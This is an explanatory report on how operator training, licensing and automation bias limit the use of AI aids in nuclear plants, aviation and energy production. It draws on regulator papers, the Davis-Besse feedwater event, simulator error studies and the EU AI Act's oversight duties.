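# Operator Competence and Human Factors as Limits on the Safe Use of AI in Nuclear Power, Aviation and Energy Production

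## What part do operators play in the safety of a plant that uses AI?

An operator is a person authorised to control a plant, aircraft or network in real time, such as a reactor operator, a pilot or a dispatcher who balances an electricity grid. Operators work in high-hazard sectors, where one failure can kill many people or contaminate a region. These industries automated much of their routine control decades ago, but they still rely on trained people to notice what the automation misses and correct it in time. Companies are now bringing AI into that work. A plant, aircraft or network is an AI-enabled system if it has a component that learned its behaviour from data and either advises the operator or acts on its own.

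Before a hazardous facility may run, its owner must produce a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the facility is safe enough to operate. The term is British, but US nuclear plants put much of the same argument into a final safety analysis report. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the common duty of licence holders to demonstrate that they adequately control the risks and to explain how. That demonstration covers people as well as equipment such as pumps and valves.

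### A crew that must cool a reactor

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. In a pressurised water reactor, steam generators remove this heat by using hot water from the core to boil a separate supply of water, called feedwater. Without feedwater, the steam generators boil dry and the core loses its normal means of cooling.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008), a training manual, describes the defences at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. If the main feedwater pumps fail, a control system detects the drop in pressure and automatically starts two auxiliary pumps. If those fail too, the crew has to cool the core directly by "feed-and-bleed", which means pumping borated water into the reactor's own cooling circuit and letting hot water out through a relief valve. The operators can do all of this from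 the control room by switching a suction valve to the borated water tank, opening another valve fully, starting two sets of pumps, and then opening the relief valve and several vents.

The circuit normally runs at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, but the high-pressure injection pumps cannot push water in above 1,630. Until the pressure falls, only the two small makeup pumps can add water, at a rated 150 gallons a minute each. Operators can raise the injection pumps' limit to roughly 1,830 by feeding them from the low-pressure pumps, but the plant's overheating procedures did not specifically cover that arrangement and left it to the operator's discretion.

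On 9 June 1985 Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater. According to the NRC's *Issue 125*, both steam generators went dry and the relief valve opened three times as the pressure climbed, failing to close promptly the third time. *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event* traces the start to a failed capacitor, which caused the loss of main feedwater; an operator then pushed the wrong buttons. Such a slip could be serious because the control system opens the auxiliary feed paths on a low water level, but cuts off feed to the affected steam generator on low steam pressure, a possible sign of a burst pipe. The relief valve's position lights showed what the electric controls had commanded rather than the valve's actual position, and only an acoustic monitor gave direct evidence of flow. The crew had contributed to the event and also had to recover the plant from it, and *Summary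 of NUREG-1154*, condensed from the NRC's investigation, records equipment faults, operator errors and extensive work by operators inside and outside the control room.

### Why designers leave some safety functions to people

Whether a safety action is left to an operator depends first on the time available. A reactor that must be shut down within seconds has an automatic system to do it, because nobody can read a panel that fast. For slower events, the US standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 gives designers criteria for deciding whether an operator may take an action or it must be automatic. According to GlobalSpec's summary, the standard sets the minimum time that a plant's design must provide before the safety analysis may take "credit" for the operator, that is, count on the action happening. These intervals are design margins, and under the standard they should not be used as the actual times for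 procedures or training.

People also fail differently from software. If every redundant channel of a digital protection system runs the same code, one defect can disable them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In its guidance on digital control systems, the NRC (2024) accepts manual action within an acceptable time as a backup for such failures. It also expects the main control room to have displays and controls, independent of the digital system, for the most critical safety functions, such as cooling the core and isolating the containment building. An applicant may propose another approach if the plant's design is comparably safe.

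In the conference paper *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology argues that some design assumptions about AI in nuclear control will always turn out wrong, so humans must stay in the loop. His example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes. But the example also counts against his argument, because the pilots in both crashes did not recover the aircraft.

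Leaving a decision to a person means accepting that they may hesitate. According to the NRC's manual on Davis-Besse, trainees should be able to explain why a supervisor might be reluctant to use feed-and-bleed, which deliberately opens the reactor's sealed circuit. This kind of judgement is part of what designers want from a crew, but it takes minutes.

A safety case that relies on the crew has to show that competent operators with a written procedure will also have indications that reveal the problem, controls that still work in the accident, and more time than they need. Under NRC guidance, manual actions during a fire should be both feasible and reliable, with timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the real steps as far as possible. Reliability is the harder standard, because one successful demonstration shows that a crew can do the task but is little evidence of how often a crew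 would fail.

This is where probabilistic risk assessment comes in: a calculation of what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. For the cooling example, the analyst multiplies along the chain of failures:

*F* = *f* × *p*ₐ × *p*ₕ

Here *f* is how often the plant loses main feedwater, *p*ₐ is the chance that the auxiliary pumps then fail, and *p*ₕ is the chance that the crew then fails to start feed-and-bleed in time. *F* is how often the core overheats by this route. With invented values of one loss of feedwater a year, a 1-in-1,000 chance of pump failure and a 1-in-100 chance of crew failure, the core overheats once in 100,000 years. If the crew's true figure is 1 in 10, perhaps because the night shift is exhausted, the core overheats once in 10,000 years, even though the equipment is the same. Human reliability analysis is used to estimate *p*ₕ. The estimate must be conditional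 on everything that has already gone wrong, including the crew's own errors.

### Inside and outside the control loop

Whether an AI tool enters this calculation directly depends on its position relative to the control loop, which Bye defines as the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. He includes the human operators in this loop. The innermost layer consists of simple controllers, such as one that holds the water in a tank at a set level. The safety layer surrounds these controllers and shuts the plant down in an emergency. The crew forms the layer outside both, working from the control room and at local controls in the plant.

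AI could be used at several of these points. During a disturbance, a model might filter the hundreds of alarms that can arrive before they reach the crew. Another might propose a diagnosis or carry out a procedure step by step. With the most automation, an AI controller could bypass the control room and run the plant, with operators able to interrupt it. In the feed-and-bleed example, AI could do harm without operating a valve. An alarm filter that hid the second feedwater failure would delay the crew's response, and a wrong diagnosis might lead them to wait for auxiliary pumps that were not coming back.

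Document search, maintenance planning and the review of past incidents are outside the loop. The AI's users in these tasks are mostly engineers, who can usually take longer over an answer than a crew can in an emergency. Bye expects human oversight to be easier for this reason, and regulation to be lighter.

An AI system that is not connected to a plant's controls can still affect its safety, however. The three regulators describe one that studies maintenance data from a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips unnecessarily more often, which causes the reactor to trip and places avoidable demands on the safety systems. Bye describes another way this can happen, in which a plant links its search tool for past incidents to a system that gives live advice in the control room. The tool is then part of the loop, even if its software is unchanged, and Bye would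 have regulators treat it as such.

### The regulators' four regions

The three regulators' joint paper sorts AI uses into four regions by how much a failure would matter and how much the AI does without a person.

| | AI informs or assists a human decision | AI decides, with a person supervising or little human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: for example, tools that help design or maintain safety systems | Region four: for example, AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |
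| **Failure has minimal or no direct effect** | Region one: more freedom to deploy | Region two: potentially less time for people to step in |

The paper distinguishes autonomy from ordinary automation. An automatic system follows rules that someone wrote in advance, as when a reactor protection system trips because a measurement crosses a limit. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody anticipated or programmed it to handle. By that definition, the system that starts Davis-Besse's auxiliary pumps is automation, and so was the 737 MAX software.

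On the horizontal scale, the regulators separate region three from region four by time rather than by who takes the action. In region three, people can verify the AI's output before anyone acts on it. In region four, a check may still be technically possible, but not within a reasonable time. An AI tool that helps engineers revise the feed-and-bleed procedure belongs in region three, because they have weeks to examine the draft and can try it on a simulator. Suppose a crew uses the same model while the steam generators are boiling dry, and the model predicts that auxiliary feedwater will be back in four minutes. If the crew cannot test that prediction in less than four minutes, the case looks much more like region four by the regulators' own criterion, even though the model is only advising. A vendor's description of a product as "advisory" is therefore little help in deciding which region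 a particular use belongs in.

The classification affects what the safety case can claim. In region three, the safety case can rest on a robust process for verifying outputs. In region four, the regulators write, either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage when it does not. The first option is hard to defend because, as of September 2024, the regulators knew of no method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component within a system, which leaves the risk equation without a value for the AI. According to Bye, an AI engineer might be pleased with a model that is right 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million.

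The regulators prefer to limit the AI's inputs or outputs with conventional systems and to use the simplest technology that will do the job. A plant could also assign the operator to catch the AI's errors. This is cheaper, but it works only if the operator has enough time and has instruments that don't depend on the AI. In 2024, the regulators found no standards specific to AI aids in reactor control rooms. They suggested that plants start from the existing standards for control rooms and safety software and look for gaps.

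### What is in use in late 2026

The AI tools now spreading through the US reactor fleet give advice from outside the control loop. In August 2026 the California company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, for commercial plants that are members of the industry's main research and safety bodies. At launch, NIVA used regulatory guides and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and it searched records of past operating events by meaning instead of by keyword, World Nuclear News reported in *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). The industry piloted both functions for six months, and the early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors.

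*IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported in October that nearly all 94 US reactors had received an offer to integrate AI into their operations this year and that most had accepted. The same article stresses, however, that NIVA and the products of its competitor Nuclearn provide their output to humans and play no part in running the plant. Nuclearn's tools search records and speed up regulatory paperwork. Southern Nuclear, which operates reactors in the south-eastern US, has had a similar search tool since June 2025. According to the American Nuclear Society's *AI at work*, the tool takes minutes to get past experience to the teams that respond to plant problems.

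NIVA's next function, AI-assisted troubleshooting plans for degraded components or system conditions, will be closer to plant operations. Robert Austin of EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, which manages the project, described it to the NRC in March 2026 in his slides, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026). Atomic Canyon was aiming for a pilot before the end of the year. An engineer who has a free week to deal with a worn pump can check such a plan thoroughly, but a shift crew with a failing pump may not have time to.

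Most examples of AI inside the loop are research. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a diagnostic aid that Argonne National Laboratory has built to advise nuclear plant operators. A program called PRO-AID compares plant data with physics-based models to identify a fault, a second program puts that reasoning into a fixed structure, and a language model then explains the result to operators in plain language. The second program restricts what the language model can produce, to stop it from inventing faults.

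Other projects aim to automate reactor control. Microsoft and the US Department of Energy have a $60 million partnership that includes using AI for this purpose at national laboratories, as Larson reported in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (2026). *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that Purdue University engineers adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically for the first time in the US, although automatic control does not require AI. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, thinks regulation and risk will keep AI from making operating decisions at commercial plants in both the short and the long term, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026).

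The chemical industry offers a small example of AI that acts. At an NRC conference in 2024, a speaker proposed using a machine-learning agent to control the level of a tank for which a classic controller was inadequate. Bye reports that the agent worked perfectly once trained. Bye then considers what a nuclear plant would need before using such an agent: strict limits on what it can read and change, tests within those limits, and a separate safety system in case it gets the level wrong.

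## How do operators in nuclear power, aviation and energy production differ from other users of AI?

A plant that relies on its crew to catch an AI system's mistakes depends on the crew's competence as well as on the software. The law requires reactor operators and airline pilots to hold licences and to pass repeated tests and medical checks. Requirements are much weaker in parts of energy production, and most people who use AI in an office or a car face no such requirements. But the licensing regimes developed around pumps, engines and conventional automation. They test whether a person can run a particular machine, which is a different skill from recognising when an AI component has gone wrong.

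### Reactor operators

In a US nuclear plant, reactor operators work the controls and senior reactor operators direct them. Each needs a personal licence from the NRC, and preparing for it takes a long time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* describes ten candidates who sat the senior exam for the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2011, from a class of 20 that had started preparing nearly two years earlier. Candidates must evaluate the state of the plant on a control-room simulator and carry out the right steps of the right procedure. They must also score at least 80% on a written paper about the technology and the rules. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* keeps the exams consistent from plant to plant.

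The licence covers one facility and only the controls it specifies, under the federal rules in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *Subpart F—Licenses*). It expires after six years, or as soon as the holder leaves the company. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under a licensed colleague, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning to the controls.

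Operators train for as long as they hold a licence, in consecutive requalification programmes of up to 24 months each. They must pass a comprehensive written exam in each programme and an operating test every year. The rules also list 27 manoeuvres and faults to practise, 12 of them every year and the other 15 every two years. The annual ones include a loss of coolant, a loss of electrical power, and the loss of both normal and emergency feedwater, which the Davis-Besse crew faced in 1985. With NRC approval, a plant may replace the list with a programme based on a systematic analysis of the job.

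Operators practise most of these emergencies on a simulator, which must reproduce how their own plant behaves and closely match its control panels. If they fail the exam or the operating test, the NRC can keep them off licensed duties until they show that they have successfully retrained, and it will not renew a licence without a pass. The NRC's *Subpart C--Medical Requirements* requires a physician to examine every applicant, and every licence holder every two years. Operators at power reactors also take part in drug and alcohol testing.

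Some of these rules may soon loosen. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules that would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff", according to ISSSource's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists what appears to be the same rule, with a final version due on 31 March 2027. Applicants with unusual reactor designs can already ask the NRC for exemptions or propose other ways of examining their operators.

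### Airline pilots

An airline pilot's authorisation is also tied to a machine, but it covers a model of aircraft rather than a single one. To fly for a US airline, a pilot normally needs an airline transport certificate, which requires 1,500 hours of flying (fewer for military pilots and graduates of some aviation degrees). To fly a jet as captain, a pilot also needs a type rating, a qualification for that model earned mostly in a full-motion simulator.

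Under the standard US rules, a captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months. Midway between these checks, the captain must take either another check or approved simulator training. First officers have longer intervals. Many large airlines instead run an alternative programme approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with its own schedule. European airlines generally check their pilots every six months. A US pilot who fails a proficiency check may not fly for the airline until they pass one.

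Pilots must also make at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days, which they may do in an approved simulator. They have medical checks more often than reactor operators do. A US captain needs a new medical certificate every 12 months, or every six months from the age of 40.

### Energy production

Energy production as a whole has no equivalent regime. A person balancing the high-voltage grid in North America must hold a certificate from NERC, the body that sets the grid's reliability standards. Candidates must pass an exam to earn the certificate and renew it every three years through continuing education, part of it in simulated operations. The certificate does not require a medical examination.

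Many oil companies require their drillers and supervisors to hold a well-control certificate, which shows that they can detect and stop an uncontrolled flow of oil or gas into the well. Certificates from the International Well Control Forum (IWCF) last two years and require a score of at least 70% in both the written and simulator assessments. The US offshore regulator makes each company responsible for its own training programme and for showing that its staff are competent.

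In a US refinery, the employer sets most of the standard for operators. Federal process-safety rules require initial training in the process and its operating procedures, then refresher training at least every three years. The employer must record how it checked that each worker understood the training, but the rules do not prescribe an exam, a number of hours or a simulator. Neither refinery operators nor operators of gas-turbine power stations need a federal licence, although some states and cities license people who run boilers.

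These differences do not closely match how dangerous the work is. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, cite it as an accident in which operators faced too many alarms and too much work. They also report that oil and gas companies often treat human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, as an afterthought when they design and run facilities. Regulation can change this. Johnsen and Park cite a 2015 finding by Britain's Health and Safety Executive that mandatory human-factors rules had a permanent effect on companies' willingness to consider the subject. Norway's petroleum regulator, for example, requires companies to follow an international standard for the design of control centres.

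| Group | Needed to start | Practice and re-testing | Medical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US reactor operator** | NRC licence for one plant; simulator test and written exam (80%) | At least 5 or 7 shifts a quarter; operating test every year; written exam in each cycle of up to 24 months | Every 2 years |
| **US airline captain** | 1,500 flying hours as a rule; type rating | 3 take-offs and landings in 90 days; check every 12 months, with a check or simulator training in between | Every 12 months; every 6 from age 40 |
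| **North American grid operator** | NERC certificate, by exam | Renewal every 3 years through continuing education | None for the certificate |
| **Driller with an IWCF certificate** | Written and simulator assessments (70% each) | New assessment every 2 years | None for the certificate |
| **US refinery operator** | Training by the employer | Refresher at least every 3 years; employer chooses the test | Employer decides |
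| **US gas-turbine plant operator** | No federal licence; some local boiler licences | Mostly the employer's choice | Mostly the employer's choice |
| **Driver of a partly automated car** | Ordinary driving licence | Usually none | Often only an eyesight test |
| **Office user of a general AI tool** | Nothing specific to the tool | None, unless the employer adds it | None |

The claim that operators will catch an AI system's errors is therefore better supported in some parts of the energy industry than in others. A nuclear plant can cite an annual test of its operators on a replica of its own control room. A refinery can make the same claim only if its company has set up a comparable test, and an outside assessor would have to examine the company's records to know whether it has.

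### Office staff and drivers

Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract needs no permission. They may be highly qualified for their work, as a lawyer or an accountant is, but that qualification doesn't cover using the chatbot. Nobody has watched them handle a wrong answer, and they often have no written procedure for checking one. But they usually have time to look up the clause, ask a colleague or leave the question until tomorrow.

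Drivers of partly automated cars have far less time to react. The car can steer, brake and keep its distance, but the driver has to watch the road and take over whenever the system makes a mistake. This legally makes the driver the safety backup, much the same job that some plants would like to give their crews. In the US and Europe, drivers need only an ordinary driving licence, and the test for it generally does not cover supervising such a system. A software update can also change how the car behaves long after the owner has read the manual.

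Unlike a driver, who can see the car drifting towards a barrier, a reactor crew cannot look at the core and has to infer its condition from instruments. These can mislead, as the relief-valve lights at Davis-Besse could. Reactor operators need intensive training partly because their view of the machine is so indirect, and an AI tool that summarises the instruments adds another layer between them and the reactor.

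Engineers and other staff with search tools such as NIVA, rather than licensed operators, use AI most in nuclear plants today. Federal rules require plants to train their engineering support staff, but these employees don't sit an NRC exam or hold an NRC licence. In this respect, an engineer who uses an AI tool to plan the repair of a safety pump is more like an office worker than a licensed operator.

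### What the training gives an operator to check against

To judge whether a machine is wrong, a user needs something to compare its output with. Operators licensed for one plant have learned how that plant normally behaves, including which readings should move together. Rehearsing emergencies extends this knowledge to conditions they may never meet in their careers. If an AI aid indicates that feedwater is recovering while the water level in the steam generators keeps falling, an operator who practises this fault every year has a good chance of noticing the contradiction.

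Crews can also check an AI's suggestion against the next step in written procedures, which engineers had months to think through. The threat of losing their licence probably gives operators a personal reason to check, though it may also discourage them from reporting mistakes. European aviation law addresses that risk by protecting staff from punishment for honest errors, but not for gross negligence. Johnsen and Park credit this approach, known as "just culture", with part of aviation's safety record.

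Control room operators also work in crews. A supervisor reads out a step, an operator carries it out, and either may notice the other's slip. Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute measured how often crews correct their errors, using recordings of licensed crews training on full-scale simulators of their own plants. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024), prepared for the NRC, reports the results. In digital control rooms, crews made 27 errors while gathering and reporting information, such as misreading an indicator. They corrected 15, either on their own or because a colleague spoke up, and left 12 (44%) uncorrected.

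Having a second person check helps, but it misses many errors. Crews were least likely to recover from errors in interpreting the situation, in both digital and older analogue control rooms. The digital figure is weak evidence because the data appear to contain only one such error. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a wrong diagnosis can make every later reading look as expected, whereas a wrong valve position is visible on a panel. An AI aid that proposes diagnoses would therefore be used for the task in which crews seem to find their own errors hardest to correct.

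### Students and licensed operators on the same simulators

The rules show how much training operators receive, but not how much it improves their performance. Idaho National Laboratory and its Korean partners have tested this by giving the same tasks to 36 licensed operators working at Korean nuclear plants and 36 nuclear engineering students at Chosun University. The students had taken courses in subjects such as reactor theory and simulator operation, and received brief training on the systems.

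The researchers used two simplified simulators in which one person at a time ran the whole plant. Rancor, from Idaho, has three windows and imitates the main features of a small reactor. Its ten scenarios include startups, a failed control rod, a loss of feedwater, and a ruptured steam generator tube with a broken indicator. The Compact Nuclear Simulator, from Korea, models a 900-megawatt Westinghouse reactor with more complicated systems and procedures, and has four scenarios. The researchers divided each run into small tasks, such as reading a gauge or moving to the next step of a procedure, and counted how many went wrong.

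| | Students | Licensed operators |
|---|---|---|
| **Rancor, all tasks** | 78 errors in 8,307 (0.94%) | 54 in 8,368 (0.65%) |
| Continuous manual control, such as steering a temperature | 22 in 44 (50%) | 15 in 43 (35%) |
| Moving between procedure steps | 9 in 993 (0.9%) | 15 in 982 (1.5%) |
| **Compact simulator, all tasks** | 86 in 9,048 (0.95%) | 28 in 9,360 (0.30%) |
| Simple actions, such as closing a valve | 9 in 963 (0.9%) | 8 in 1,041 (0.8%) |
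| Working out the overall state of the plant | 9 in 30 (30%) | 0 in 30 |

The professionals' error rate was about a third lower than the students' on Rancor and about two-thirds lower on the more complex simulator. One plausible reason is that the more complex simulator is closer to the plants the operators run, so more of what they know applies. Rancor's simplified layout was new to the professionals too, and they failed more than a third of its continuous control tasks. They also made more mistakes than the students when moving between steps of Rancor's procedures, mostly by leaving steps out.

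Both groups were about equally good at simple actions on the compact simulator, but there was a large gap in understanding. The students misjudged the overall state of the plant in nine cases out of 30, and the operators in none. Thirty is a small number, and Park and colleagues estimate that an error rate of up to about 6% would still be consistent with the operators' result. Their range for the students is 18% to 45%, so the two ranges do not overlap.

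That is encouraging if operators are to judge an AI system's output, because they need to know what the plant is doing to judge it. However, neither simulator included an AI adviser, so the experiment did not test how operators respond to wrong advice. The comparison also leaves out ordinary AI users, since the students had studied reactors and followed written procedures. A person without that background would presumably have done worse, but the experiment did not measure how much. Studies of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking other evidence, directly address whether expertise still protects people from a machine's confident wrong answers.

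These figures also do not show that licensed crews rarely make errors in a real control room. In the Korean recordings from full-scale simulators, operators made 189 errors in 31,962 tasks, or 0.59%. These crews faced harder events, including ten runs of the feed-and-bleed procedure after a loss of all feedwater. Most of their errors were omissions. They made 37 errors in 2,762 attempts to operate simple controls, a higher rate than either group had on the compact simulator. A few of the task types in this total come from analogue control rooms, so the overall rate is only a rough guide.

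### What the licence does not cover

The US requalification list comes close to covering AI in a few places. Every two years, operators practise for a failed nuclear instrument, a lost channel of the protection system, and a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. In each case, they learn that the equipment can be wrong and what the error will look like. But the equipment is conventional, and engineers can describe most of its faults in advance.

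According to the 2024 paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC, reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of their plant and will readily notice when one is misbehaving. They also learn to trust their panel indications, because these are reliable and predictable. An operator who doubts a gauge can compare it with another channel that measures the same thing. The regulators point out that users of many AI systems have little information about how the system got from its inputs to its output. There may be no second channel to check, and the habit of trusting gauges could mislead operators when they use AI.

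AI components also fail in ways that a conventional fault list does not include. Johnsen and Park, drawing on a US National Academies report, note that a model may perform well only in situations its training data covered. It may recognise objects poorly when its inputs are noisy, or carry biases from a limited set of examples. Because it works by matching patterns, it may also fail to capture cause and effect. These problems can all occur without triggering an alarm. An AI aid trained on data from normal operation could keep giving fluent, well-formatted answers during an accident, when the plant is in a state its training data did not include.

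Operators can be properly licensed and still not know about a change in their automation, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Pilots moved to the MAX on their existing 737 type rating after a short computer-based course, without a simulator session. Boeing had left the flight-control software involved in both crashes out of the pilots' manuals, and before the first crash, crews were not taught that it existed. After the second crash, the FAA required pilots to complete simulator training before the MAX returned to service. If an AI model's owner retrained it every few months, operators would face the same problem repeatedly, and a two-year training cycle could easily lag behind the changes.

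### The regulators' advice on training

CNSC, ONR and NRC recommend that a plant develop a training programme whenever it introduces a new system, including AI. They suggest that, beyond basic knowledge of the tool, the programme may need to cover how to identify AI failures, how to take control from the AI or correct it, and how to restore it afterwards. A crew that has switched off a faulty aid needs a way to decide whether the aid is fit to use again, and the plant needs to establish this before a failure occurs. The regulators also want training programmes that can change as the AI does.

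Over the longer term, as AI takes over parts of a job, an employer may be tempted to fill it with less qualified people. The paper advises plants to consider keeping a minimum level of qualification for such jobs, with enough trained people to provide backup. Otherwise a plant could rely on its operators to catch the AI's errors after it has stopped requiring the knowledge they need to do so. Even well-qualified people may lose skills they no longer use.

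All this is advice, and the paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance from any of the three regulators. It gives no hours, test scenarios or pass mark. A plant that wanted to go further could add AI failures to its annual operating test. For example, an instructor might feed the aid a false sensor reading and see how long the crew follows the aid.

The nuclear industry is starting to bring AI into operator training simulators. In October 2026, Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported a partnership between Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions. Their planned tools would let instructors write scenarios in plain language and generate summaries of trainee performance. Nuclearn also wants to use simulator data to build decision support for operators. If the crew and the AI both learn from the same simulator, and it misrepresents some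 aspect of the plant, they may make the same mistake. A safety case that treats the crew as an independent check on the AI would then overstate the protection they provide.

Even good training has limits as a safeguard. Safety engineers rank protective measures by effectiveness in a "hierarchy of controls". Removing the hazard comes first, then substituting something safer, then engineering measures such as better alarms. Training and procedures come fourth, ahead only of personal protective equipment. Johnsen and Park use this ranking to argue that companies should start with design. For an AI aid, that could mean showing the raw instrument readings next to its advice, so that the operator doesn't have to remember to look for them.

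### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than the three regulators by putting competence requirements into law. Its AI Act sets a light duty for AI in general and stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk.

The EU AI Act's lighter duty concerns AI literacy. From 2 February 2025, it required companies that supply or use AI to take measures, as far as they could, to give their staff a sufficient understanding of AI, whether they worked in an office or a control room. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission itself to encourage such training. Even the original duty required no exam or set number of training hours, so it was never comparable to an operator's licence.

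The Act sets firmer duties for high-risk systems. Suppliers must design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The Act also requires that the overseer be able to stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act does not define how much competence is necessary.

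The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity or gas. A tool that helps protect a grid or a power station could therefore fall under these duties, while a tool that searches old maintenance records probably would not. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts.

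Johnsen and Park argue that the Act's idea of human oversight is too narrow because it centres on designing systems that people can monitor and interrupt. They prefer "meaningful human control", which also covers staffing, workload, working conditions and what an organisation learns from its accidents. In a crisis, they note, it can take people 10 minutes to notice a problem, understand it and act correctly. Even with an excellent stop button and a well-trained overseer, a system could do its damage within that time.

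Most of the EU AI Act, including the duty to appoint competent overseers, does not apply directly to aircraft and other products under the EU's civil aviation law. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new aviation rules. Any specific duty to train pilots on a cockpit AI would therefore come from aviation law, alongside the type ratings and simulator checks pilots already need.

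## Does professional training protect operators from trusting a wrong machine output?

Training and experience make operators less likely to follow a wrong machine output, but they do not make the error rare. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, first with pilots using conventional automation and more recently with AI. The evidence is strongest for cockpits, while much of the answer for reactor control rooms still has to be inferred.

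### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, an operator might delay feed-and-bleed because of a wrong AI prediction. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. An operator could overlook a low water level, for instance, because an AI filter hid the alarm.

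People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which researchers call disuse, under-reliance or algorithm aversion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, treats good reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. An operator who rejected everything an AI aid produced would catch all its errors and still fail by this standard. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of AI users must check both whether they catch mistakes and whether they leave correct output alone.

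People learn how far to trust a machine mainly by using it. If an operator consults an AI aid once a shift and it is right 99% of the time, the operator will meet about two errors a year, and every check in between will seem like wasted effort. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, calls the result "learned carelessness" and warns that a review aid with 95% accuracy may cause its worst failures after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports experiments that support the idea that this develops over time, in which people over-relied on an AI's recommendations more as they went on using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct its errors if this took extra effort or if they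 had a favourable view of AI.

False alarms, by contrast, make people trust a machine less. An operator who has investigated twenty warnings and found nothing will probably be slow to investigate the next one. Professionals may also distrust advice because they would have done the job differently. In one experiment, air traffic controllers responded more positively to advice when the suggested distance between aircraft was closer to their own preferred margin.

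### Pilots and a false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in a simulator whose automation sometimes failed or gave false information. In one event, the automation falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indications of a real fire, but virtually all of them still shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Pilots in this research programme had even said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine based on such an alert, Stein reports. Given time to think, they had rejected the argument for a shutdown, which is that an airliner can fly on one engine and a real fire is worse than a needless shutdown.

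The same research group ran more controlled tests with students. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a test in which 80 undergraduates steered a marker with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond to an event. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction in six others.

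| What the aid did | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Gave a correct prompt (88 events)** | 94% | 82% |
| **Gave no prompt (6 events)** | 59% | 97% |
| **Gave a wrong instruction (6 events)** | 35% | Not compared |
| **All 100 events** | 89% | 84% |

The aid improved the students' overall score, which is a large part of why companies buy such systems. It did harm only on the events it got wrong, but that harm was severe. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. On these figures, a plant could show that an AI aid improves its crews' average performance even though the crews had become much worse at catching the aid's mistakes, which is the one task the safety case needs them for.

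The pilots' task was too different for a direct comparison of error rates. Still, their responses to the false engine fire show no sign that professional experience protected them.

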